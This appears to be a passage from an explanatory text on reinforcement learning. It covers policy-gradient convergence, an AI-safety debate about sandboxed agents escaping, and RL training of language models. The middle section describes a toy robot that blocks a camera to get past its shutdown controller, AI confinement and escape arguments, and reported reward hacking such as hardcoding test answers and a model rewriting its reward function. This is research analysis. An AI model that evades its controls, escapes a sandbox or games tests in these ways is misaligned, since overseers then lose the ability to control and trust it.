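An example in the same paper shows how much c can matter. An agent chooses among three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and at first it chooses the worst one with probability 0.94. If the other probabilities are 0.05 for the best action and 0.01 for the second-best, the agent gets close to the best policy within 100 updates. If those two probabilities are swapped, it takes more than 7,000.

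In the slow case, both good actions are far better than the agent's average reward of about 0.15. But the second-best action is five times as likely as the best one, so the gradient raises its score more than four times as fast. The agent soon picks it almost every time, and the average reward approaches 0.9. The best action is then only 0.1 better than average and still very unlikely, so the gradient raises its score very slowly.

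With one state and equal starting probabilities, this doesn't happen. Mei and colleagues show that the best action's probability only rises in this case, so with K actions, c is at least 1/K and the shortfall is at most 5K²/t. They caution that equal starting probabilities are not enough when the learner has only noisy estimates of the gradient.

One remedy is to reward the policy for staying random, which is called entropy regularisation. Mei and colleagues proved that this makes the remaining error shrink exponentially with the number of updates, although the learner approaches a slightly randomised policy instead of the best one. The entropy reward keeps the probability of every action above some minimum, so the gradient never fades completely. But they note that this randomness doesn't depend on what the agent is still uncertain about, so it doesn't solve the exploration problem.

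### Exponential time with an exact gradient

With many states, c can become extraordinarily small. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems in which the learner has every apparent advantage. It knows the exact gradient, starts episodes in all states equally often, and initially gives every available action the same probability. It still needs at least

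(c₁ / η) × S^(2^(c₂ / (1 − γ)))

updates to get the average shortfall down to 0.07, where η is the step size, S is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to look, and it appears in an exponent of an exponent.

The construction is a chain of key states in which each one depends on the states below it. In a key state the agent has three options:

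- It can cash out, which ends the episode with a reward of about 0.5.
- It can continue toward the key state one below, for no immediate reward. This is always the best choice, because an agent that continues all the way down earns nearly 1.
- It can gamble, which also pays about 0.5 and usually ends the episode, but has a small chance of leading to the key state two below.

Continuing is better than cashing out only if the agent has already learned what to do further down. Until then, the gradient makes continuing less and less likely. Once the agent has learned what to do in the key state two below, gambling beats cashing out and becomes the agent's usual choice. Continuing eventually becomes the best option in practice too, but by then the agent almost never chooses it.

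Suppose the agent needed T updates to master the key state two below. Li and colleagues show that by then the probability of continuing will have fallen to around 1/T^1.5. The softmax gradient is proportional to that probability, so recovering takes about T^1.5 more updates. T^1.5 then takes the place of T for the next key state that depends on this one. If the first delay is 1,000 updates, and we ignore constants, the next four are about 32,000, 5.6 million, 13 billion and 1.5 quadrillion.

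Even the lowest states are slow to learn because Li and colleagues include many identical copies of them. Training is equally likely to start in any state, so each copy gets only a small share of it, and these easy states take a number of updates proportional to S.

In the ten-step chain with varied starts, p₁ also fell at first, but only to 0.47, because the agent learned the later steps quickly. Li and colleagues arranged the rewards so that the decline lasts much longer and each delay lengthens the next. OpenAI Five had a milder form of the same problem with Roshan.

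This worst-case result shows that even an exact gradient and broad starts can't guarantee reasonable speed for the plain softmax method. It relies on a carefully designed problem with a very large number of states, so it doesn't show that ordinary tasks behave this way.

The natural policy gradient, a relative of PPO, avoids this problem by rescaling the gradient so that an action's current probability no longer weakens the push toward it. Each update multiplies the probability of an action by exp(ηA / (1 − γ)), then scales the probabilities to add up to 1. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this method gets within ε of the best return in at most 2 / ((1 − γ)² ε) updates, whatever the number of states or the mismatch coefficient. At a discount of one percent per step, getting within 0.1 takes at most 200,000 updates.

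But this guarantee assumes that the learner knows the exact advantage of every action in every state. In the fifty-step chain, the learner must know that continuing is good at step 50, even though an agent that starts at step 1 has almost certainly never been there. When Agarwal and colleagues let the learner approximate these advantages, the bound again included the mismatch coefficient, multiplied by the approximation error.

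### Which assumptions fail for large networks

The theorems for tabular policies assume an exact gradient, separate parameters for each state, and training that starts from a broad range of states. Training a large neural network on a complex task usually violates all three assumptions, though some violations are more serious than others.

Having to estimate the gradient mostly increases the number of samples needed. Fazel and colleagues showed that estimates are good enough in linear-quadratic control. In other settings, larger batches help unless success is too rare to appear in a batch of any practical size. Noise can also push a softmax policy toward a poor action early on, and the probability of the best action may then take a long time to recover.

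The effect of replacing the table with a neural network is less clear. A network uses the same parameters in many states, and the two-state example shows that this sharing can create a trap. But a large network can represent many different policies, so it may nearly satisfy closure under policy improvement. The one-step problem also resembles supervised learning, where there is some evidence that large networks rarely get stuck in poor local optima. Bhandari and Russo's theorem suggests a way to apply that evidence to reinforcement learning, but only if training also covers the right states.

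Broad starts are the hardest to replace. Mei and colleagues give a simple example in which training never starts in one state and no other state leads there. The gradient for that state is exactly zero, and the learner can settle permanently on a bad policy. Starting in every state equally often is not a solution in a large problem either. A system described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible states, and the mismatch coefficient could be almost that large if all starts are equally likely.

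The starting states therefore have to be concentrated where a good policy would go. Human demonstrations or an archive like Go-Explore's can supply such states. A starting policy that already reaches them fairly often would also help, so theorems about language models put conditions on the starting policy's coverage.

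## The argument over boxed agents and learned planners, 2011 to 2026

One side of a long-running argument in AI safety holds that an agent trained inside a closed environment will not learn to escape it, because escaping is too distant a plan for the reward gradient to find. The other side replies that training only has to produce an agent that plans well, and the agent can then look for a way out itself.

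### Early writing on confinement

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Its answers would affect the world even if it were perfectly sealed, and a skilled Oracle might trick, bribe or blackmail its readers into letting it out. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a protocol for a more secure enclosure, but claimed only that it might delay the harm. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) considered how to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle any kind of intellectual task, and warned that some goals would give such a system an incentive to tamper with its test environment.

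These worries all assume a system that can already plan an escape. The argument from the reward gradient is a reason to doubt that training would ever produce such a system.

### Why training might not find the exit

Suppose developers train an agent on programming tasks in a sandbox and reward it when its code passes a set of tests. None of the steps toward an escape from the sandbox makes the code more likely to pass, and each takes time away from the task. Episodes in which the agent takes these steps therefore earn less than average, so training makes the first steps of an escape rarer. If nothing outside the sandbox affects the test results, even a complete escape earns no extra reward that would reinforce it.

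In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a related argument about policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. These algorithms use reward to adjust the network after the agent has acted, which strengthens the habits and reasoning that led to the action. Turner thought many people misunderstood this when they expected a very capable agent trained this way to pursue reward for its own sake, if necessary by seizing control of whatever delivers it. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. The updates strengthen the robot's tendencies to spot trash, grab it and carry it to the can. They have never strengthened a plan to press the button, so the robot may work out what the button does and still have no motive to press it.

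Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the best policy for its reward. Turner points out that if this guarantee held for a person, and an extremely rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, the learning process would eventually make that person travel there to take it. People can avoid this because they don't try everything, and a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to agents in the real world. The theorems in the previous section likewise needed training to cover every state that matters.

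In the discussion under the essay, one example describes a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows little about animals. He reasons that wolves with sniper rifles would have an enormous advantage, so wolves will eventually evolve rifles. He is right about the advantage, but no series of small mutations leads from a wolf to a wolf with a rifle. Similarly, knowing that a behaviour would earn more reward is not enough to predict that training will produce it.

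Another example from that discussion, closer to a sandbox escape, is a hypothetical StarCraft glitch that awards a million points for a sequence of 300 precise actions. A policy that got each action right 90 percent of the time would complete the sequence about once in 53 trillion attempts, so training would almost certainly never reinforce it.

This argument is correct about the update rule, since a policy gradient learner can reinforce only what it samples. But the conclusion about sandboxes depends on two more assumptions. The first is that the steps toward the exit are useless on their own, which was false for the hide-and-seek agents that learned to exploit errors in their simulated physics. The second is that training itself must find the escape plan.

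### Two levels of search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, challenged the second premise. They distinguished two places where a search can happen. Training searches over the network's parameters, usually by following a gradient. The trained network may also carry out a search of its own while it runs, with its parameters fixed, by considering possible plans and choosing the one that scores best by some internal standard. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer and a network that searches in this way a mesa-optimizer. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta" and has nothing to do with Minsky's flat-topped hills.)

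AlphaZero used both kinds of search, but its programmers wrote the tree search by hand. Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would produce a searching network without anyone building the search in. They measured the work of finding a good policy in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Their simple model gives the total work that goes into each situation as

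(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training supplies P bits, and there are N situations that each need their own policy. The network's own search adds x bits each time it runs, and building that search uses f(x) of the training bits. The rest go into ready-made habits, which must be divided among all N situations.

If each bit of run-time search takes 50 bits of training, spending those 50 bits on habits instead would give each of 10 situations 5 bits, which is better than the single bit from search. With 1,000 situations, each would get only 0.05 bits, so search would be 20 times better. The more varied the training, the more it favours a network that can plan. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions, including that a search procedure takes the same amount of training to build however many situations there are.

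They give a second reason for expecting planners, which applies even if the training environment never varies. Listing every turn in a long maze takes more information than describing a general method for solving mazes. A training process that favours short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver even if it used only one maze.

This changes what the wolf example shows. Evolution never gave wolves rifles, but it did produce humans, who invented rifles by thinking. That required a gradient toward brains that could plan, but none toward rifles. Hubinger and colleagues use the same analogy, with computers instead of rifles, although they warn that it won't survive close scrutiny.

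But the original difficulty can return at this level. Hubinger and colleagues accepted that a local search such as gradient descent will find a planner only if a roughly rising path leads to it, a condition they discussed under the name reachability. A large part of a planning algorithm might have to be in place before it improves performance. They expected larger networks, and networks that can store intermediate results, to make planners easier to reach, and a penalty on running time to make them less likely. They offered no experiments, because they thought learned planners would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

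A network's internal standard can also differ from the reward. If every door in training is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to look for red things, and in a building with blue doors it would skilfully navigate to red objects rather than doors. Something outside the sandbox might therefore help a planner meet its internal standard even if it didn't increase the reward.

### Armstrong's block-pushing robot

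*A toy model of the control problem* (Armstrong, 2015) described a small world in which getting around a safeguard is the best plan. A robot moves on a five-by-seven grid with six blocks and a hole in the bottom right corner. Its designers want it to push one block into the hole and stop. A camera looks along the bottom row toward the hole, and a simple controller switches the robot off as soon as the camera detects a block there.

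The robot earns a reward of 1, and no more, for having a block in the hole at the end, minus a tiny penalty for each move. But the system is noisy, so each block in the hole has only a 99 percent chance of earning the reward. Two blocks raise the chance to 99.99 percent, and six make it almost certain. The robot therefore does best if it can push in more blocks before the controller reacts:

1. It pushes a block into the bottom row, where it blocks the camera's view.
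2. It pushes the other five blocks into the hole.
3. It goes back to the first block and pushes that in too. The camera now sees a block in the hole and the controller switches the robot off, too late.

The extra blocks add at most 0.01 to the expected reward, so this pays only if the penalty for moving is very small.

In a later post, *Toy model of the AI control problem*, Armstrong programmed a simplified version. The program calculated the value of every action in every position by working backwards, one move per round, so the number of rounds roughly measures how far ahead the robot can plan.

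| Planning depth | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Moves at random |
| 6 | Pushes one block into the hole and is switched off |
| 17 | Blocks the camera and pushes in two blocks |
| 20 | Blocks the camera and pushes in all the blocks by the most efficient route |
| 45 | Follows the best plan from any starting position |

The same reward and controller produce the intended behaviour at a depth of 6 and the camera trick at a depth of 17. *AI Risk Demos*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, concludes from models like this that we don't need to ask whether an AI has evil intent, because the most straightforward approaches lead to the bad solutions.

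Armstrong also claimed that a Q-learning agent with no model of the camera or the controller could learn the trick by trial and error. That is possible in principle, but the trick is a distant plan. If only one sequence of 17 moves worked, an agent choosing randomly among four directions would find it about once in 17 billion attempts, compared with once in about 4,000 for a sequence of six. Many sequences work, so the real odds are better. But the agent will probably first learn to push in one block, which ends the episode.

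Branwen and a collaborator built a browser version in which a deep Q-network learned by trial and error. They lowered each block's chance of earning the reward to 80 percent because learning was very slow at 99 percent. The agent seemed to learn to push in a block within 3,000 actions. By 30,000, it seemed to be pushing a block into the bottom row first, but Branwen found it hard to tell what it had learned. A reader of Armstrong's later post had tried to make the demonstration misbehave and reported that the strategy the designers wanted was the best one under its rules. Armstrong's calculation shows that a robot with enough foresight will choose the trick, but the demonstration is weak evidence that a simple learner would discover it by trial and error.

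Commenters on the original post objected that somebody would notice the robot learning to misbehave, and that the designers could end the episode whenever something blocked the camera. The first objection is stronger against trial and error than against planning. A learner without a model would have to block the camera many times before it mastered the plan, whereas a planner could carry out the plan on its first attempt.

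The table also suggests that training on many tasks might get past the problem of the half-built planner. Armstrong lists no new behaviour between depths 6 and 17, so on this task alone a learner would gain little from planning ten moves ahead instead of six. But a learner trained on many tasks would meet some that need seven moves of foresight, some that need eight, and so on. Each small improvement in planning would increase its reward on some task, and none of those tasks would have to involve a camera. This would provide the rising path that Hubinger and colleagues require, as long as planning ability improves gradually and carries over from one task to another.

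### Christiano's answer to Turner

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Turner in a comment on the 2022 essay. He agreed that gradient descent does not find the best possible policy, and that learned policies probably don't purely optimise anything. But he thought that once an agent understands the world well, it will usually get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task. He therefore expected training to favour agents that choose actions this way.

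Turner's robot never presses the button, so it is never rewarded for pressing it. Christiano answered that the agent doesn't need that experience. Unless developers take extraordinary care, ordinary training already includes cases where the reward doesn't match performance on the intended task. For example, a programming agent will sometimes write faulty code that passes the tests and good code that fails them. In every such case, an agent that predicts which code will pass earns more reward than one that tries to write good code. Training can strengthen a general habit of working out what will score well, long before the agent has a chance to seize any button.

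Christiano compared this to the language model GPT-3. It presumably began with simple statistical associations between words, yet training somehow led it to represent their meanings. If gradient descent could get from associations to meanings, he saw no reason it couldn't get from doing the task to pursuing reward. Turner replied that GPT-3 learned from text that always supplied the right next word, so its gradient pointed toward the desired output, whereas a reinforcement learner gets feedback only on what it tries.

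Turner added that an agent can influence its own training. Suppose an agent has learned to value raspberries, which earn a reward of 1, and knows that a maze contains a blueberry worth 100. If it understands that eating the blueberry would change its values, it might stay out of the maze, and the gradient toward blueberries would then be zero. Another commenter objected that an agent able to foresee that change would also foresee the larger reward. He predicted that EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would go for the blueberry.

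Turner and Christiano agree that gradient descent is local, and Turner accepted that an agent forced to experience the reward from seizing the button would come to seek it. They disagree about whether ordinary training episodes already reward an agent for thinking about reward. They also disagree about what to expect when a policy would score higher but nobody can describe the steps that lead to it. Christiano considers the higher score a strong reason, though not proof, to expect that policy, while Turner considers this inference the gunsmith's mistake.

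Christiano's and Turner's positions have different implications for sandboxes, though neither was writing about them. If Christiano is right, an agent may leave a sandbox the first time it sees that leaving would raise its score, even if it has never done anything similar. If Turner is right, it will leave only if something it has learned to value is easier to get outside. That would not guarantee safety, because, as a colleague quoted in Turner's essay suspected, an AI might want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values.

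Turner (2025) returned to the question in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, after language models had begun to cheat on programming tasks. He distinguished finding an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers into the code, from trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake. Almost all the known cases were of the first kind. In an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead its model Claude step by step toward rewriting its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials by Turner's count.

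Turner also withdrew his 2022 argument that agents would develop other values before they knew what reward was. Language models have already learned about reward from text when reinforcement learning begins, so training may strengthen reward-seeking reasoning that is already there. More relevant to sandboxes, a reply to the 2025 essay noted that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to want to solve the task, in a sense closer to earning the reward than to doing what people intended, and that they sometimes do strange new things at run time that training never explicitly rewarded.

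Later evidence gave Christiano's view some support. In 2026, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research taught versions of o3 from different stages of training that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training more often did what the grader rewarded. However, the models were choosing between ways of doing a task, not seizing control of the reward.

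### Removing the reason to leave

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a box that would hold even if the agent knew exactly how to get out. Their starting point was AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and plans perfectly on the basis of its beliefs. It has no local optima to get stuck in. According to the journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), if AIXI had any way to take over the world and maximise its own reward, it would find it and use it. The proposal therefore makes escape useless to the agent:

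1. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a response and a reward between 0 and 1.
2. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.
3. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero.
4. The next episode begins only when an operator is back in the room and the door is locked.

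Anything the agent causes outside the box happens too late to affect the rewards it maximizes. In the fifty-step chain, this means there is no reward at the far end, so it doesn't matter whether the agent can get there. Ordinary sandboxes lack this property. If an agent can reach another computer during an episode and find the answer to its task there, leaving the sandbox raises its score.

The agent still has to learn that influence outside the room is useless. Random exploration could be dangerous, so a human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes. The agent is more likely to ask for help when it expects to learn more from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues proved that these requests become rare and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, if its initial hypotheses include the truth.

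A harder problem is that the agent may be wrong about where its reward comes from. *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, illustrates this with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. If nobody has interfered with the camera, the agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is whatever the camera sees. In the sealed room, the agent might similarly believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. It might then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change the stored number.

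To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a hypothesis's initial probability by a number β (beta) below 1. If β is 0.1, needing five more units makes a hypothesis 100,000 times less likely at the start. They assume that any accurate hypothesis in which outside events can affect the current reward needs more memory, because it has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. Given this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually has no incentive to affect the outside world approaches 1 as β approaches zero. They offer modest evidence for the assumption. Among the better-performing programs on a public set of test tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

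The guarantee covers only the agent's eventual behaviour, so it does not rule out dangerous plans early on. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that no information can leave the sealed room. The algorithm is "not remotely tractable", because it has to simulate the whole world under a huge number of hypotheses. The agent also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this a fault that people could safely correct by trial and error, but a convincing wrong answer could still do harm once the operator acts on it.

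### What each position predicts

A single escape would not settle the argument. A language model's earlier training text might have described the same flaw, or reinforcement learning might have rewarded the model for exploiting similar ones. Judging between the positions requires knowing what the starting policy could already do, which steps training rewarded, and whether the agent worked out its plan during the episode.

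Turner stated his prediction explicitly in 2025. It concerns systems that must choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. The prediction would be wrong if standard training produced a system that chose the reward more than 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks, by trying to influence the reward signal itself. The other predictions in the table follow from the arguments.

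| Position | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training cannot find the exit | Agents leave only by routes whose separate steps earned reward, and the behaviour builds up gradually | An agent leaves an unfamiliar environment on an early attempt, by a route that training never rewarded |
| Training can produce a planner (Hubinger and colleagues) | More varied training makes agents better at finding new routes, including routes out | Agents improve at their training tasks but get no better at planning in unfamiliar situations |
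| Training favours pursuing reward (Christiano) | As training continues, agents increasingly do what the grader rewards when it differs from what people intended | Agents that know what the grader rewards continue to do the intended task, at a cost in reward |
| Reward is not the goal (Turner) | Agents find unintended solutions but rarely interfere with the reward signal for its own sake | Standard training produces an agent that reliably prefers reward to doing the task |
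| The incentive decides (Cohen and colleagues) | Capable agents try to leave when something outside can raise their reward in the current episode | An agent that cares only about the current episode, and knows that nothing outside can affect it, still tries to leave |

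## Reinforcement learning on language models, 2025 and 2026

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, each token it generates is an action, and a complete response is an episode. A response to a hard mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens, and usually the only reward is for a correct final answer. Such an episode has far more steps than the fifty-step chain.

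### What pretraining changes

Before any reinforcement learning, developers pretrain the network to predict the next token in an enormous amount of human text, which produces the base model. An untrained network that picked among 50,000 tokens at random would write a particular 20-token sentence about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts. A base model nearly always writes grammatical, relevant sentences, and it often begins a problem in a sensible way. Most of the tokens in a solution are then almost certain, and success depends on the much smaller number of places where several tokens are plausible.

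In the fifty-step chain, this would be like raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 before reinforcement learning starts, which makes it practical to reach the end of the chain. The reward gradient did not contribute to this increase, because the text supplied the right next token at every step.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

Developers often train language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or code that must pass a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The most common algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which appeared in 2024. It is a simplified form of PPO that needs no second network to estimate future rewards. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, describe the standard version, which works like this:

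1. The model writes a group of responses to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage.
5. A gradient step makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on how much each token's probability can usefully change keeps the step small, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference model.

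The group's average reward serves the same purpose as the baseline in REINFORCE. A rare success has a large effect when it occurs. If one response in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. If half of them succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1.

GRPO credits whole responses, so a successful response that includes a pointless detour also reinforces the detour. Comparing responses to the same problem corrects some of these errors. Suppose 4 of 16 responses succeed, and 3 of the 4 successes draw a diagram, while only 3 of the 12 failures do. The total push toward diagrams is proportional to the difference between the two shares, 75 percent minus 25 percent, so diagrams become more common.

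If all 16 responses fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. At a success rate of 0.001, about 98.4 percent of groups of 16 contain no success, and the model learns nothing about the problem from them. This is a case of unsampled success, and the model's chance of solving the problem can change only through what it learns from other problems.

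A behaviour that could appear on any problem has more chances to be sampled than one specific to a single problem. In one typical set-up, each update uses 8 responses to each of 128 problems, so a thousand updates cover about a million responses. A behaviour that the base model shows once in 100,000 responses would appear about ten times. If a response with that behaviour earns a reward and the other seven responses to the same problem fail, it gets the largest advantage possible.

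### Counting successes with pass@k

Researchers usually measure what a model can solve with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success, pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a success rate of 1 percent, 256 attempts all fail with probability 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8 percent, so pass@256 is about 92 percent. The chance that a GRPO group of 16 contains a success is pass@16.

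| Success rate per attempt | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 2.5% | 10% |

A benchmark score averages pass@k over many problems, so a model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at k = 256. For example, if a base model solves each of two problems in 2 percent of attempts, its pass@1 is 2 percent and its pass@256 is 99 percent. If the trained model solves one problem in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the other, its pass@1 rises to 45 percent but its pass@256 falls to 50 percent.

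### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

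The pattern was the same in programming, where code can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. Lucky guesses could produce such a result in math, where a model with hundreds of tries may reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one sound solution. On AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, 5 out of 6 did.

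They then calculated how likely the base model was to write the trained model's responses. These responses were about as probable as the ones the base model was most likely to write itself. This suggests that training had selected from what the base model already did, although the test covered only two problems.

Six reinforcement learning methods gave similar results, and using groups of 32 responses instead of 8 helped only slightly. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns to predict a stronger model's worked solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve. A network of that size could evidently learn to solve more problems when trained on worked solutions.

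Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model bounds what current training methods can achieve, but they left open whether much longer training would change this. Their measure cannot distinguish a problem that a model will never solve from one that it solves once in 100,000 attempts. As they note, even random sampling of tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. They did show that the base model could already solve many of the problems that the trained models solved, if given a few hundred attempts.

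Reinforcement learning is still important even when it discovers nothing new, because it can make a plan practical by raising its success rate from one in 300 to one in two. A model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts is of little use to someone who can't check the answers, and an agent that acts in the world may get only one try.

### Solutions gained and lost

The main challenge to this conclusion came from ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. Its developers reported that prolonged training made some problems solvable that the starting model had failed even with many attempts. Four of them then helped to examine the claim more closely, with Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*

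Wu and colleagues compared results on individual questions instead of comparing averages. They gave each model the same number of attempts before and after training, up to 8,192 per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some puzzles, and recorded which questions each version solved at least once.

| Trained model | Both solve | Only after training | Only before training | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
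| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion (mathematics, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model tested lost more questions than it gained. Some of these changes must be due to luck, because a model that solves a question on average once in 8,192 attempts will fail all 8,192 attempts in more than a third of tests. But ProRL lost 175 questions and gained 48, and luck alone would have divided those 223 changes about evenly.

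ProRL's results also varied widely by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, it succeeded in 96 percent of single attempts, up from 12 percent for the starting model, though both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28 percent with one attempt, compared with the starting model's 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent. An earlier version of ProRL kept its lead on three other tasks at every number of attempts tested. Of the 48 questions that only the later version solved, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning adds more on tasks the model learned less about in pretraining.

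These counts show gains that an average would hide, so the claim of "no new abilities" is too strong. They do not show whether a model solved a new question because it had learned a new method or because it now carries out an old one without mistakes.

### Building new skills from old ones

An artificial task lets researchers control what a model knows before reinforcement learning. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used next-token prediction to teach a language model a set of functions that transform strings of letters, each separately. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that required applying one function to the output of another.

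The model learned to solve pairs of functions that it had never seen together, and then longer combinations than any in its reinforcement learning. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Neither next-token training on the same data nor reinforcement learning on single functions produced these results. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found little new ability because they used tasks where the base model already had a good pass@k, which left little to discover.

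Other experiments found that a combination of skills can be too far from what a model already does for reinforcement learning to find it directly. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar study with chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked if the model had first seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples it didn't help, although the model could solve the parts separately. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model had to apply four string functions in a row. Reinforcement learning alone never reached 3 percent accuracy. Supervised training on combined examples raised accuracy to about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning after that brought it to about 50 percent, with half as much training in total.

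The success rate at the start may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a model applies each function in a chain correctly 20 percent of the time. It gets two in a row right once in 25 attempts, so almost half of all groups of 16 attempts contain a success. It gets four in a row right once in 625 attempts, so only about one group in 40 does. Training on pairs can raise the 20 percent rate, which makes success on longer chains more likely. *Composition-RL* (2026) found this kind of progress with ordinary problems joined together. Training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 percent.

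Combining known skills is also easier than inventing a new approach. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 percent on those skills, but stayed near zero on most problems that needed a different strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The model could combine features it had learned separately, but scored near zero on unfamiliar kinds of motion, such as perfectly repeating paths. These results come from small models with limited training, so they may not hold for larger ones.

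### Shortcuts in an invented grammar

It is hard to know what a commercial base model has already seen in training. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on an invented grammar. One rule lets the model replace "dff" with "b". The model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter, and it was rewarded only for ending on the right letter in the right format.

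The researchers set a length limit of 256 tokens and chose many problems whose ordinary solutions were too long to fit. Pretraining had included only single replacements, but to solve these problems the model needed shortcuts that did several at once. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in a single step.

On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It first got better at single replacements. Valid shortcuts started becoming more common after about 5,000 updates and outnumbered single replacements after about 12,500. The reward did not depend on whether the steps followed the rules, so the model could have learned to use invalid shortcuts. But these were also common in failed responses,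 and GRPO's comparison of responses within each group made them rarer.

Three-fifths of the training problems had ordinary solutions short enough to fit. The model could solve these without shortcuts, and any useful shortcut it happened to try on them could later help with harder problems. This resembles the graded series of problems Minsky recommended in 1961.

The model never reliably developed shortcuts when its pretraining text seldom contained several reductions in a row. Adding more reductions scattered among other moves didn't help.

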